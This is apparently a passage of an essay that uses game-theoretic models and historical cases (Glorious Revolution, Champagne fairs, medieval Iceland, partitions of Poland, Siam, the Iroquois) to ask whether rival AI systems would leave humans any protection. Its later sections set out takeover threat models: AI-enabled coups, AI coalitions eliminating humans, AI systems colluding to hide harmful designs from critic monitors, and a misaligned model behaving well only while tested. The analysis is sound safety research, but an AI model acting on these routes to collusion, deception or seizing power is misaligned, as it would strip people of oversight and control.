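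But the king might rob the farmers next. Suppose that if they stand aside once, neither group ever helps the other again, and each year the king robs one of the two at random. The farmers can then expect only 8 a year. If δ is again the discount factor, this time from one year to the next, they help the merchants if

9 + 10δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 10 + 8δ/(1 − δ), so δ ≥ 1/3.

A king who expects both groups to resist gets 0 if he robs the merchants and 4 if he doesn't, so he leaves them alone. This arrangement is self-enforcing, but submission can be too. If each group expects the other not to resist, neither gains by resisting alone, and the king can rob one of them every year.

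He can also try to split them. Say he gives the farmers 1 out of every 4 that he takes from the merchants and promises never to rob them. They now get 11 a year for standing aside, more than they would have if he respected everyone's rights. The merchants can only hope that the farmers distrust him. Let *p* be the chance that he betrays the farmers next year, after which they can expect 8 a year. They then refuse his offer if

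9 + 10δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 11 + (11 − 3*p*)δ/(1 − δ).

When δ is 0.9, they refuse only if *p* is at least about 41 percent. A king known for keeping his bargains could therefore be more dangerous to the merchants than a treacherous one.

Even farmers who are willing to help need to know when to do it. If they think a new tax on merchants is lawful, the merchants will resist alone and lose. A constitution can help by giving both groups the same test. Under a rule that only parliament may raise taxes, both can treat any tax without parliament's consent as a reason to resist, whoever pays it. The written rule can't enforce itself, but each group can expect the other to act on it.

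Weingast applied his model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. In the early 1680s, the Crown moved against its Whig opponents with the support of the rival Tories. James II then turned on the Tories as well. Leading men from both parties invited the Dutch prince William of Orange to intervene, and many of James's officers deserted him. The Bill of Rights of 1689 listed acts the Crown must not commit, such as raising money without Parliament's consent. The episode fits the model, but William also brought a large army, so it doesn't show that English citizens could have restrained James by themselves.

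Law in general may work in a similar way. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, explain legal order without assuming that a government does all the enforcing. People need a shared way to decide which acts are wrong, but many of them can then help punish an offender, for instance by refusing to deal with the offender. A court without police could make those decisions if enough people were willing to enforce them.

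Most new constitutions fail, however, and the median democracy lasts only sixteen years, according to research cited by Mittal and Weingast in *Constitutional Stability and the Deferential Court*. The American Constitution is therefore a poor guide to how well such arrangements usually work.

Desierto and Koyama, in *The political power of civil society*, distinguish political insiders, who directly weaken a ruler by joining the opposition, from ordinary citizens, who can weaken him only indirectly. A ruler therefore has reason to concentrate on the insiders. Bandeira (2024) studies when a constitution can restrain a powerful leader who can bribe or threaten the self-interested people who are supposed to enforce it. A general who must choose between a president and a constitution is in much the same position as the guard commander whom plotters offer a job.

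### A king who no longer needs his subjects

In the table, joint resistance always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability *r*, and that the king keeps his 8 whenever it fails. He now expects 8(1 − *r*) from robbing the merchants, so he respects their rights only if

8(1 − *r*) ≤ 4, so *r* ≥ 0.5.

The farmers also have less reason to help, because their sacrifice might achieve nothing. If a failed revolt leads to the same yearly robberies as standing aside, they help only if 2*r*δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1. They need a δ of at least 1/3 when *r* is 1 and at least 1/2 when *r* is 0.5. If *r* is zero, they won't help however patient they are. Both groups then submit, and the king can rob both of them every year, even if the constitution's text hasn't changed and judges still cite it.

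Unarmed citizens seldom defeat an army. When they force a ruler to give way, it is often because they have stopped working or paying taxes, or because soldiers refuse to shoot people like their own relatives. The value of *r* therefore depends on how much the ruler needs the citizens. A general strike may do little harm to a king who pays foreign mercenaries with income from a gold mine. Gold income similarly helped make Hemedti's forces in Sudan independent of Bashir.

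Citizens who have lost the ability to resist may be in further trouble if their ruler doesn't need what they produce. A king who lives off the harvest has to leave the farmers enough seed to plant next year, but a king who doesn't need the harvest might prefer to have their land.

But a ruler's need for people doesn't always protect them. American slaveholders depended on the labour of the people they enslaved, but those people could seldom withhold it, because slaveholders could use violence against anyone who refused to work and call on militias and courts for help. Workers gain power over a ruler when they can all stop work at once and survive his response.

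The model also suggests that a constitution could fail with little warning. The king respects the merchants' rights as *r* falls from 0.9 to 0.5, then robs them once it drops just below 0.5. Real rulers don't know *r* exactly and might test it with small violations first, which would give citizens some notice. Still, citizens can't tell from two hundred years of obedience how close a ruler is to the point where he would gain more by disobeying.

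*Sovereignty as Exchange of Political Property Rights* uses "sovereign" for a party to political exchanges that don't depend on a third party to enforce them, and traces sovereignty to bargains between holders of political power. If that is right, people who lose all their political power may also be left out of those bargains.

### Private judges at the Champagne fairs

Merchants who trade with strangers can also punish cheats without a ruler, at least in theory. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) takes its case from the fairs of Champagne, in what is now north-eastern France, where merchants from Flanders, Italy and elsewhere met in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. A merchant who sold bad cloth might leave before the buyer noticed, and the two might never meet again.

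Suppose an honest deal is worth 10 to each merchant, while a merchant who cheats gets 20 and costs his partner 10. A private judge at the fair keeps a list of merchants who have ignored his judgments, but he can't arrest anyone or seize goods. Before a deal, each merchant can pay the judge 1 to find out whether the other is on the list. If one of them then cheats, the judge orders him to pay his partner 15.

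An honest merchant earns 9 at each fair after paying the fee. One who cheats and then pays the judgment keeps only 4. He could refuse to pay, but he would then earn nothing at later fairs, because merchants who check the list will not deal with him. He therefore does better to pay if

9δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 15, so δ ≥ 0.625,

where δ is now the value of waiting from one fair to the next. If merchants are at least this patient, cheating doesn't pay at all.

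Merchants also need a reason to buy the information, since each would like to save the fee and let others check the list. The judge can give them one by hearing complaints only from merchants who paid to check the list before trading. Anyone who skips the fee then has no remedy if his partner cheats. A dishonest judge might threaten to list honest merchants unless they bribe him. He would risk losing future fees, which depend on merchants coming back, but a judge about to retire might try it.

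Brin's boycott of AI systems would work in a similar way. The calculation shows that it requires an AI system to value its future dealings more than whatever it can gain by breaking the rules once, and to be unable to come back under another name.

The real fairs had more government than the calculation includes. The counts of Champagne protected travelling merchants and appointed wardens who heard disputes and could use force against debtors. The fairs are therefore weak evidence that private judges can replace a state, even if the theory is sound.

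The theory also has a problem when the victim is not a merchant. Suppose a cloth dealer drives his wagons through a peasant's field and ruins the crop. Other merchants avoid a known cheat because he may cheat them too, but a man who tramples crops may still be honest about cloth. If they refused to deal with him, each would give up a profit of 9 for the peasant's sake. The peasant could ask the judge to put the dealer on the list, but the judge lives on the merchants' fees. AI systems might have as little reason to boycott a system that harmed humans but dealt honestly with other AIs.

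### Iceland without a king

Medieval Iceland had a legislature and courts, but no king, army or police. From about 930, free men met every summer at the Althing, a national assembly where chieftains made law and their appointees judged disputes. The only paid official was the law-speaker, who recited the law from memory.

A farmer who won a case had to enforce the judgment himself, usually with help from his chieftain and neighbours. If the loser refused to comply, a court could declare him an outlaw. Anyone could then kill him without owing his family compensation, and sheltering him was an offence. A loser who was stronger than the winner might still comply, because refusing would also give his other enemies a chance to attack him.

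A poor farmer could still win a judgment he couldn't enforce, but Icelandic law let him transfer his claim to someone stronger. A powerful man might take the case for the compensation or to improve his reputation as a protector. A farmer could also leave his chieftain for another one. As long as several dozen chieftaincies competed for followers, a chieftain who let his farmers be robbed risked losing their support.

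Iceland is therefore better evidence than the fairs for people who hope that rivalry can protect the weak. The strong had a reason to punish each other for harming weaker people, because farmers could offer them such things as money and armed support in a feud. But slaves could not choose a chieftain. Humans might find similar protectors if they had claims that a rival AI system could collect, perhaps because AI systems could legally own property and courts could award it as damages. A human with no enforceable claim would have little to offer a protector.

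The arrangement lasted for more than three hundred years, far longer than the median democracy in the research that Mittal and Weingast cite. It failed as power became concentrated. Chieftains could buy, inherit and share chieftaincies, and by the 1220s about six families held most of them. Many farmers could no longer find an independent protector nearby. A church tithe introduced in the 1090s may also have contributed, because it gave chieftains who owned churches an income that did not depend on keeping followers.

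The leading families then fought each other for decades. Benson (1999) points out in *An Economic Theory of the Evolution of Governance* that some people are especially good at violence and that institutions can develop to help them extort wealth together. In Iceland, chieftains who had once competed to protect farmers increasingly made them fight in the families' wars and pay for them. King Haakon IV of Norway drew several of the rivals into his service, and between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders accepted his rule and agreed to pay him taxes. They had kept order without a sovereign for centuries, until a few families became too powerful for everyone else to restrain.

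### If governments could manage without people

Madison could assume an upper limit on the size of a tyrant's army because its soldiers had to come from the population. A government with automated weapons would face other limits, such as how many machines it could build and power. Citizens might then no longer outnumber its forces, and the machines, unlike soldiers, would have no relatives among the people they were sent to control.

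Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, argues that governments, companies and armies now face limits that nobody had to write into law. Employees can refuse to take part in lawbreaking, or can tell the public about it. Fisher believes most soldiers would never fire on civilians, even under a direct order. An institution also fails if its staff leave. If AI systems did all the work of these employees and soldiers, the leaders alone might hold power.

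This could happen slowly, in a process AI researchers have begun to call *gradual disempowerment*. A government might come to collect most of its revenue from a few AI companies instead of people's wages. It might use AI systems to administer its services and then to guard its buildings. No step would require breaking the constitution, and each might save money. In the model, *r* would fall while the ruler still had reason to behave.

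It could also happen quickly, through an *AI-enabled coup*, in which a small group uses AI systems to seize power. Ordinary plotters depend on officers who can betray them and soldiers who can refuse to leave their barracks. A commander whose automated forces obey only him doesn't need to share power with a rival commander like Hemedti. Counterbalancing also depends mainly on each force having a separate incentive to resist, which machines controlled by one person would lack.

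One reply is that complete automation may be a long way off. Data centres need technicians, power stations and spare parts, and the people who provide them can still refuse. This protection depends on how many of those people a ruler needs. Ten million striking workers are hard to buy off, but if he needs only two thousand engineers, he can pay them extremely well or threaten their families, as Bandeira's enforcers might expect.

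Engineers could also train military AI systems to refuse illegal orders. This might preserve some of the protection that soldiers' consciences provide now, and a reliable system might refuse more often than a frightened conscript. But ten thousand copies of one model may all refuse or all obey, which is unlikely with that many soldiers. A person who secretly altered that model could change the loyalty of the whole force. Mixing models from different developers might reduce this risk only partly, because their errors are often correlated. A misaligned AI might also learn to refuse orders only while its developers were testing it.

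Fisher proposes giving the legislature and the courts AI systems too, so that they can oversee an executive that uses them. He wants this done before strong AI arrives, because citizens may lack the power to insist on it afterwards. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go further and treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and businesses. They propose checks and balances among all four, and acknowledge that these presuppose a structure of government that can distribute power. Their proposal could help keep power divided while such a government exists, but they don't explain who would divide power again if the AI systems had taken most of it.

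People don't necessarily lose their rights when nobody needs their work. Many countries support pensioners and severely disabled people who could neither strike effectively nor fight an army. Governments do this partly because these people vote, and partly because their relatives and other citizens care about them. So people can be protected without being strong themselves, but only if some people with power are on their side. A human leader with an automated army might still care about his fellow citizens, but a group of misaligned AI systems might include none that cared about them.

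In *The Federalist 51*, Madison gave a reason why the strong might accept limits even if they do not care about the weak. He argued that where the stronger can freely oppress the weaker, even the strong are uncertain of their position, so they may come to want a government that protects everyone. Hamilton observed that someone who gains from injustice today may be its victim tomorrow. AI systems might have good reason to fear this, since a newer model could soon make any of them weak. But they could respond with a rule that protects outdated AI systems and not humans, unless they had reason to think that a system that harmed humans would be more likely to harm other AI systems later.

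## Rivals with no ruler above them and the fate of the weak

Madison hoped that the strong might protect the weak out of fear for their own future. Whether the strong have reason to do so depends on who could gang up on whom. In 2008, the economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin modelled this for regimes in which no rules govern the transfer of power and members of a ruling group can get rid of each other. In their model, the weak sometimes survive even though nobody cares about them.

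### When the strong need the weak

Each party in the model has a known amount of power. Any group with more than half of the remaining power can eliminate everyone else without loss to itself, whether by killing them or stripping them of all influence. The survivors may then turn on each other in the same way, since they cannot make binding promises. Each party wants above all to survive and, after that, to hold the largest possible share of the remaining power.

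A coalition is *self-enforcing* here if no smaller group within it both holds more than half of its power and is self-enforcing itself. The definition is recursive, so one can apply it by starting with the smallest coalitions. A single party is self-enforcing because nobody is left to eliminate it. Two parties of unequal power are not, because the stronger can eliminate the weaker. Three parties of unequal power are self-enforcing as long as none is stronger than the other two together. Any two of them could eliminate the third, but the stronger of the two could then eliminate the weaker, so the weaker refuses to take part.

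The economist Gordon Tullock argued that a junta tends to shrink to one man as its members plot against each other. A trio of this kind can avoid that because its members foresee what would follow the first betrayal.

Suppose two AI systems have power 7 and 8, and humans have 2.5. The stronger system can't win alone, because the other two parties together have 9.5. If the two systems joined forces to eliminate the humans, the weaker system would then have to face the stronger one alone, and would lose. The weaker system therefore keeps the humans alive to protect itself. By the same reasoning, humans should never help the stronger system eliminate the weaker one.

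If humans have only 0.5, the stronger system, with 8, outweighs the weaker system and humans, who have 7.5 together, and eliminates both. Humans survive in this example only if they have at least 1, the difference between the rivals. If the two systems had 7 and 7.4 instead, humans would be safe with 0.5.

This protection can disappear even if humans lose nothing. Suppose both AI systems double in power every year while humans stay at 2.5. After one year the systems have 14 and 16, and humans can still make up the difference. After two years they have 28 and 32. The difference is now 4, so the stronger system can eliminate everyone else.

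A third AI system changes the calculation. If the systems have power of 6, 7 and 8 and humans have 0.5, the three systems form a self-enforcing coalition, because none outweighs the other two combined. They eliminate the humans and then keep the peace. None of them would rather keep the humans instead of a rival, because humans are too weak to form a stable trio with two of the systems. A trio of 0.5, 6 and 7, for example, would fail because 7 is more than the other two combined.

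With a power of 2.5, humans could form a self-enforcing trio with any two of the systems. The winning coalition is the trio with the least total power, 2.5, 6 and 7, because it gives each of its members the largest share. The system with 7 has 45 percent of the power in this trio, but would have only 33 percent in a trio of AI systems. The three eliminate the system with 8, which is the strongest. Humans are the weakest party but survive because the other two members need their power.

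In the general version of the model, eliminating someone can require more than a bare majority. Suppose it takes more than 60 percent of the remaining power, perhaps because computer systems are easier to defend than to attack. Two AI systems with power 7 and 8 are now safe from each other, since the stronger has only 53 percent of their combined power. But if humans have 2.5, the two systems together hold 86 percent of all the power, so they can eliminate the humans without then having to fear each other. Brin and the Foresight Institute want AI systems to be similar in strength. If that similarity also made the systems safe from each other, they might no longer need human allies.

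Real conflicts differ from the model in ways that could help or hurt the weak. In the model, elimination always succeeds and the attackers suffer no losses. If fighting brought heavy losses, a strong party might leave a harmless neighbour alone. But real power is hard to measure, so the system with a power of 7 might wrongly believe it could hold off the system with 8, and join in eliminating the humans. A strong party that valued the weak for their own sake could also protect them, but only if it was among the survivors.

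### Balance-of-power theory

States have lived in anarchy for thousands of years, so their history gives some idea of how often rivalry protects anyone. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known modern version of *balance-of-power theory* in 1979. He argued that states have nobody to turn to for help, so those that want to survive must look after themselves. When one state grows too strong, the others build up their own armies or ally against it. A weak state has good reason to join the weaker side, since the stronger side would not need it after winning. Waltz expected balances to form again and again, even if no government intended them. European states combined against Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler.

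Ancient China is a harder case for the theory. Seven large states competed during the Warring States period, and Qin, in the west, grew stronger than the others. They allied against it several times, but each preferred to let the rest do the fighting. Qin befriended distant states while it attacked nearby ones, and it bribed ministers to break up the alliances. Between 230 and 221 BC, it conquered all six of its rivals. The coalition model leaves out this reluctance to fight, because it assumes that members lose nothing by eliminating a rival.

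Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, examined whether balances generally held outside modern Europe. They found that one state often came to dominate and stayed dominant, and that balancing did little to explain the cases in which none did. The companion volume, *Balance of Power in World History* (2007), edited by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, contains only eight case studies, and scholars can dispute which systems are typical. But *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a blog post by a reviewer of four books on the subject, also concludes that the stronger versions of the theory are untenable given the evidence. A weaker version might be consistent with the evidence, but it would have to give up Waltz's link between what states fear and how the whole system turns out.

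Even a balance that holds doesn't protect every state in it. The great powers may stay roughly equal by sharing out a smaller one.

### Which states die

Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, defines *state death* as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945, a state died every three years on average, although there were only about a third as many states as there are now. About a quarter of all states died violently in those years. In her book *State Death*, Fazal notes that half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, though not all of them were conquered.

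By Fazal's count, about half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later returned, and nationalist resistance made a return more likely. Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths found that the number of non-Western states fell in the nineteenth century from 1816–20 onward, according to *Before Colonization* in the Asian Review of Books. Many of those states, including Korea and Cambodia, came back, usually when colonial rule ended. But a state can return only if its people survive the conquest, and a misaligned AI might have no use for the people it conquers.

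Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found that a state's power was a poor predictor of its survival, but that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were particularly vulnerable. As she explains in *Putin is breaking 70 years of norms by invading Ukraine*, the great powers on either side often did not trust each other to leave the buffer alone.

A small example shows how mistrust can destroy a buffer that both rivals would like to keep. Say an intact buffer is worth 3 to each of them, because it keeps their armies apart. A rival that holds back while the other seizes the buffer gets 0. Seizing at least part of it is worth 2, whatever the other does. If *p* is the chance that the other rival will hold back, then holding back is worth 3*p*, so a rival does it only if

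3*p* ≥ 2, so *p* ≥ 2/3.

If each thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the other will attack, both attack.

Territorial disputes might explain the deaths of buffer states better than their position between rivals does, since disputes over land could cause both the rivalry around a state and the attacks on it. In *When States Die*, Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012) examined both territorial and geographic routes to state death. *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) compares the two explanations using a set of political units that is wider than recognised states. It reports strong support for the danger of being a buffer and none for the territorial explanation. Buffers were also more likely to lose their wars.

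This seems to contradict the coalition model, in which a weak party between two rivals can be quite safe. The results probably differ because eliminating a party in the model doesn't make the winner stronger, whereas a state that conquers a buffer gains its land, taxes and recruits. Each rival then has a reason to take the buffer before the other does. Humans who still ran the data centres and power stations would have something to bargain with, but rival AI systems would also have more to gain by conquering them.

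### Poland

Eighteenth-century Poland was a large country with a weak government. A single member of its parliament could block a law. In 1717, under Russian pressure, the parliament limited the army to 24,000 men. Russia, Prussia and Austria each had an army several times that size.

Catherine II of Russia at first preferred to control all of Poland through a king whose election she had arranged. But war with the Ottoman Empire began in 1768, and her victories alarmed Austria. Her ally, Frederick II of Prussia, did not want to fight Austria on her behalf, so he promoted a deal in which Russia would give up some of its gains from the Ottomans and all three powers would take land from Poland instead. In 1772, they took nearly a third of the country.

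The partition preserved the balance among the three powers at Poland's expense. The powers were like the rivals with 6, 7 and 8, who can settle matters among themselves because a party with 0.5 is no use to any of them as an ally.

Poland then tried to become stronger. It planned an army of 100,000, allied with Prussia in 1790 and adopted a constitution in 1791 that abolished the parliamentary veto. Russia invaded in 1792, before the army was ready. Prussia refused to help its ally and, the next year, joined Russia in taking more Polish land. After an uprising in 1794, the three powers divided what was left. Trying to gain strength can be dangerous for a weak party, because its neighbours have reason to attack before it succeeds.

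Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, writes that the great powers met the partitions of Poland with resignation. In 1854, the English jurist Robert Phillimore wrote that great jurists of all countries had condemned the partitions. Poland had ceased to exist as a state almost sixty years earlier and did not regain its independence until 1918.

### Siam

Siam, now Thailand, lay between two empires. By 1886, Britain had conquered Burma to the west, and France controlled Cambodia and Vietnam to the east. In July 1893, French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok and then blockaded the coast. King Chulalongkorn hoped for British help, but Britain advised him to give in. Siam ceded its land east of the Mekong River, which makes up most of present-day Laos.

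Britain would not fight for Siam, but it did not want the French army next to Burma. In January 1896, Britain and France signed a declaration, with no Siamese signatory, that neither would send troops into central Siam without the other's consent. This raised *p* in the buffer calculation, because each government could be more confident that the other would hold back.

Siam stayed independent but lost substantial territory and some of its sovereignty. The declaration did not cover its outlying provinces, and Siam ceded land in western Cambodia to France in 1907 and its rights over four Malay states to Britain in 1909. It had also given up control of its tariffs and the right to try many foreigners in its own courts under a series of treaties, the first with Britain in 1855.

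Chulalongkorn deserves some of the credit for Siam's survival. He modernised the administration and gave up provinces before a war could destroy his government. But Poland's leaders had also made reforms and concessions. Siam's distance from London and Paris was perhaps more important. Neither Britain nor France feared for its own survival if the other gained influence in Bangkok, whereas Poland's neighbours all had armies on its borders.

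Diplomatic recognition may have helped as well. Fazal found that African and Asian states with only commercial treaties were more likely to die than states in Latin America and the Middle East that hosted the imperial powers' embassies and consulates. Siam had hosted a British consul since the 1850s. But empires may have sent diplomats mainly to places they did not expect to conquer, so the diplomats may not have been what kept those states safe.

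The evidence on commercial treaties counts against the Foresight Institute's hope that trade will keep AI systems peaceful towards people. Britain signed treaties with Sindh, Punjab and Nagpur, which many Indian leaders understood as recognition of their statehood. Britain annexed all three between 1843 and 1854.

### The Iroquois between two empires

The Iroquois, or Haudenosaunee, were a confederacy of five and later six nations in what is now New York State. By 1700, they had lost about half of their fighting men in wars with New France and its allies and had little more than a thousand left. The French held Canada to the north, and the English colonies lay to the south and east.

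In the summer of 1701, Iroquois delegates made peace at Montreal and promised to stay neutral in wars between France and England. In the same weeks, other delegates at Albany renewed their friendship with the English and gave the English king a deed to western hunting grounds, many of which they no longer controlled.

For the next half-century, the confederacy stayed out of most of the fighting, though some members took part. Both empires gave the confederacy's leaders guns, cloth and other presents to keep them from joining the other side. The Iroquois held the main route between Albany and the Great Lakes. If either empire had attacked them, it would have driven them to join its rival, which might then have gained the route too. They were much weaker than either empire but, like the third party with 2.5, could affect which one won.

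The strategy worked only as long as neither empire won. In 1759, as Britain began to win the Seven Years' War, many Iroquois warriors joined its attack on the French fort at Niagara. Montreal surrendered the next year, and France gave up Canada in the peace treaty of 1763. According to the model, the Iroquois should not have helped the stronger rival defeat the weaker one. But they were probably too weak to save New France, and being on the winning side when the war ended was better than being neutral.

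Jeffery Amherst, the British commander, then cut back the presents because he saw no reason to keep buying good behaviour. In 1763, many nations around the Great Lakes attacked British forts, and some of the Seneca, the westernmost Iroquois nation, joined the attacks. Britain restored the presents and forbade settlers to move west of the Appalachian Mountains. People who have lost their second patron may therefore still have some influence if they can make themselves hard to rule.

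But settlers ignored the boundary, and the British did little to stop them. The confederacy split during the American Revolution, with most of its nations fighting for Britain. When Britain made peace in 1783, the treaty did not mention them. They lost most of their remaining land over the next fifteen years.

Humans who played AI systems off against each other would face the same difficulty. They might have to support whichever system was losing, even if the other one had treated them better. They would also have to know which system was losing, and the systems would have a strong incentive to mislead them.

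### Rules that protected only the rule-makers

In the eighteenth century, European wars often spread to the colonies or began there. But Goettlich found that, between 1815 and 1914, no European state conquered territory from another's formally established colonies. No sovereign enforced this restraint. The finding doesn't cover the United States, which took Puerto Rico and the Philippines from Spain in 1898.

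Goettlich calls the practice an "etiquette of thieves". European governments saw each other as members of a community of civilised nations with a legal right to their boundaries, a status they denied to the people they colonised. They also came to justify colonies by trade and a mission to "civilise", and a war with other Europeans seemed likely to damage both. Within Europe, movements for national unification still gave governments reasons to redraw borders by force, but nobody thought such claims applied in the colonies.

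In September 1898, an army under the British general Herbert Kitchener killed more than 10,000 Sudanese at Omdurman. Less than three weeks later, Kitchener reached Fashoda, farther up the Nile, where a small French expedition had raised its flag. Britain and France nearly went to war over Fashoda, but the officers there treated each other politely, and France eventually withdrew its men. Fashoda is one of Goettlich's two main examples of how empires avoided fighting each other.

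British sea power is a partly different explanation for the restraint, since France had little chance of holding Fashoda against Britain's larger navy. Goettlich regards laws and norms as the main cause, and they help explain why empires also respected the colonies of weak countries such as Portugal. Whichever mattered more, the restraint did not help the Sudanese. In 1885, Russian troops defeated an Afghan force at Panjdeh and nearly provoked a war with Britain. The two empires likewise settled the dispute by agreeing on the Afghan border between themselves.

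These arrangements resemble the peace in which AI systems police harm to each other but not to humans. European governments' rules allowed them to conquer other peoples, so they did not have to conspire or break the rules to do it. AI systems might similarly agree not to take each other's computers or power stations, while treating whatever humans hold as free to take.

### Why conquest declined after 1945

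Weak states have been much safer since the Second World War. Fazal finds that violent state death almost stopped. Goettlich reproduces political scientist Mark Zacher's figures on territorial wars between states, which show how abruptly the results of these wars changed.

| Period | Territorial conflicts | Conflicts that redistributed territory | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1648–1712 | 19 | 15 | 79% |
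| 1713–1814 | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| 1815–1917 | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| 1918–1945 | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| 1946–2000 | 40 | 12 | 30% |

After 1945 the number of states grew and they still fought over territory, but they rarely gained any. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has survived since. If weak states are safe because of something that works without an enforcer, their record would be the best historical evidence that humans could be safe among stronger AI systems.

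Fazal gives much of the credit to a norm against conquest, which governments wrote into the United Nations Charter in 1945. Some states obey it because they regard conquest as unthinkable, others because they value stability or fear punishment. In *The Territorial Integrity Norm and Interstate Territorial Claims*, Hensel and Frederick measured the norm's strength in several ways and found that as it grew stronger, states made fewer new claims to territory, and existing claims were less likely to end in military conquest. But nuclear weapons, trade and American power also changed the world in the same decades, so the norm's own effect is hard to isolate.

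Nuclear weapons made war between the great powers too dangerous to start over a province. This probably helped keep Europe's borders in place, but it doesn't explain why dozens of new African states, with no nuclear weapons and often no nuclear ally, also kept the borders they inherited. The coalition model even suggests that rivals who cannot destroy each other should find it easier to divide up the weak. The United States and the Soviet Union did dominate many smaller countries, but each also armed the other's opponents, which made occupation harder.

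The United States also enforced the norm. Fazal writes that it came out of the war much stronger than its allies and regarded enforcement as essential to global stability. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove it out within months. After rebels invaded Costa Rica from Nicaragua in 1955, the United States sold Costa Rica four fighter planes for a dollar each. But American enforcement was selective. Indonesia, an American partner, invaded East Timor in 1975 and stayed for twenty-four years.

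*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) reports that attempts to conquer parts of states, unlike attempts to conquer whole ones, remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), the political scientist's book *Taking Territory* similarly shows that large conquests have waned while small, targeted seizures have persisted. If most governments had come to think of conquest as wrong, small seizures should have become rare as well. It seems more likely that many governments still want land but take only as much as they expect others to tolerate.

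Powerful states found other ways to control their neighbours. When the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, it installed a friendlier government and claimed no territory. Fazal attributes the rise of such imposed governments to the norm, which changed how states pursued their aims but not the aims themselves. Hungary remained a state but could not leave the Soviet alliance. Humans might likewise keep their governments and borders while AI systems made all the important decisions.

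The norm and its enforcement are hard to separate because each supports the other. The rule against conquest gives governments a shared test for when to punish, much as a constitution can give citizens a shared test for when to resist. Iraq's annexation of all of Kuwait clearly broke the rule, whereas governments can argue for years about who owns an island. But the test is useful only if the governments applying it can hurt the offender.

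They could do this to Iraq far more easily than to Russia. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many governments imposed sanctions and sent weapons, but no coalition went to war to expel the Russian army. Fazal points out that Russia is much more powerful than Iraq was and has nuclear weapons. She also argues that protecting Ukraine's sovereignty is probably not worth a third world war. The weapons that help prevent war between great powers therefore shield a great power that attacks a weaker country. Ukraine has depended mainly on its own soldiers, who could fight back with foreign help. Humans might not be able to do the same against AI systems much stronger than themselves.

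Small states are even more vulnerable if the enforcer itself wants their land. Goettlich notes that the American president has threatened to take over Canada, Greenland, Gaza and the Panama Canal. Panama, like Costa Rica, has no army.

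## Whether AI systems could collude without an enforcer of their own

In the coalition model, the weaker of two AI systems refuses to help eliminate humans because it would then face the stronger one alone. The stronger system could promise not to attack, but nothing would enforce the promise. Generals Burhan and Hemedti had the same problem in Sudan after they removed the civilians from power. If AI systems trusted each other as little as the two generals did, their rivalry might give humans some protection even without a sovereign. Writers on AI disagree about whether AI systems would have this much trouble trusting each other.

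### Drexler's conditions

The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts part of his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, that designers can readily avoid collusion. He says collusion is easiest among a few similar actors who can talk freely, deal with each other repeatedly and see what the others do. It is harder among many actors who have different histories and opposed objectives, can exchange little information, make only one decision each and know little about their situation. It is also harder when it needs everyone's cooperation, because a single defector can then expose it.

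Suppose a city asks AI systems to design the software for its traffic lights. Several systems propose designs, ten others look for faults in each one, and officials read the criticisms and choose a design. A system that wants to hide something harmful in its design needs all ten critics to stay quiet, but it can't talk to them and they can't talk to each other. The critics also remember nothing of earlier designs, so the system can't reward them later for staying quiet. A cartel would collapse under these conditions because its members would lose no future profits by betraying it.

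Drexler adds that designers have practical reasons to choose most of these conditions anyway. Competing proposals and varied critics give better answers, a model that treats each problem afresh gives more stable results, and a system usually needs only information relevant to its task.

Even weak critics can be likely to expose a harmful design if there are enough of them and they decide independently. If each of ten critics has a 20 percent chance of reporting the design, the probability that none does is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. But different models often share errors, and they might share a goal too, so the actual probability could be much higher.

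Drexler's argument also covers only systems that answer questions, and it assumes that people can control what information reaches them during development and use. An agent that runs a business for months, remembers its dealings and negotiates with other agents meets few of his conditions, and so do the AI individuals that Brin wants. Brin needs these individuals to have registered names, long lives and reputations so that others can hold them responsible for their past conduct. But with those features they would know each other and meet repeatedly, which Drexler says helps collusion.

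In Drexler's scheme, the designers are in effect the enforcer. They decide which systems run, what each one knows and what happens after a critic raises an alarm. Drexler gives a reason to think people with this power could get useful work out of AI systems they don't trust, including help building defences against dangerous AI. His argument doesn't cover rival AI systems that have taken this power for themselves.

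### Why smarter systems might find a way

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two American AI researchers, expect AI systems to collude if they are clever enough to matter. In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer the question *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* by comparing humans to a few children who nominally govern a city of sociopaths. The sociopaths belong to warring factions, and the children use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who reports a plot. This can work only until the sociopaths are able to take the chest.

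The plotters in this story need not like each other or want the same things. Suppose two AI systems could together seize resources worth 100 to either of them and split them equally, while humans would pay 20 to a system that exposes the plot. Call *s* the chance that the plot succeeds and *t* the chance that the partner then honours the split. If a system gets nothing when the plot fails or the partner cheats, joining is worth 50*st*, so it joins if

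50*st* > 20, or *st* > 0.4.

If the plot is certain to succeed, the system's trust in its partner, *t*, only has to be above 0.4. If the plot has an even chance of success, *t* must be above 0.8. If humans raised the reward to 40, *st* would have to be above 0.8. But humans can't offer more than they have or are willing to give up, and the systems must believe that humans will pay.

The supplement argues that the stakes would be unusually high if people asked misaligned AI systems to help build an aligned superintelligence, one that reliably pursues human goals. If the systems succeeded, they would lose any later chance to take the world's resources for themselves, so they would have the most reason to plot just before they finished.

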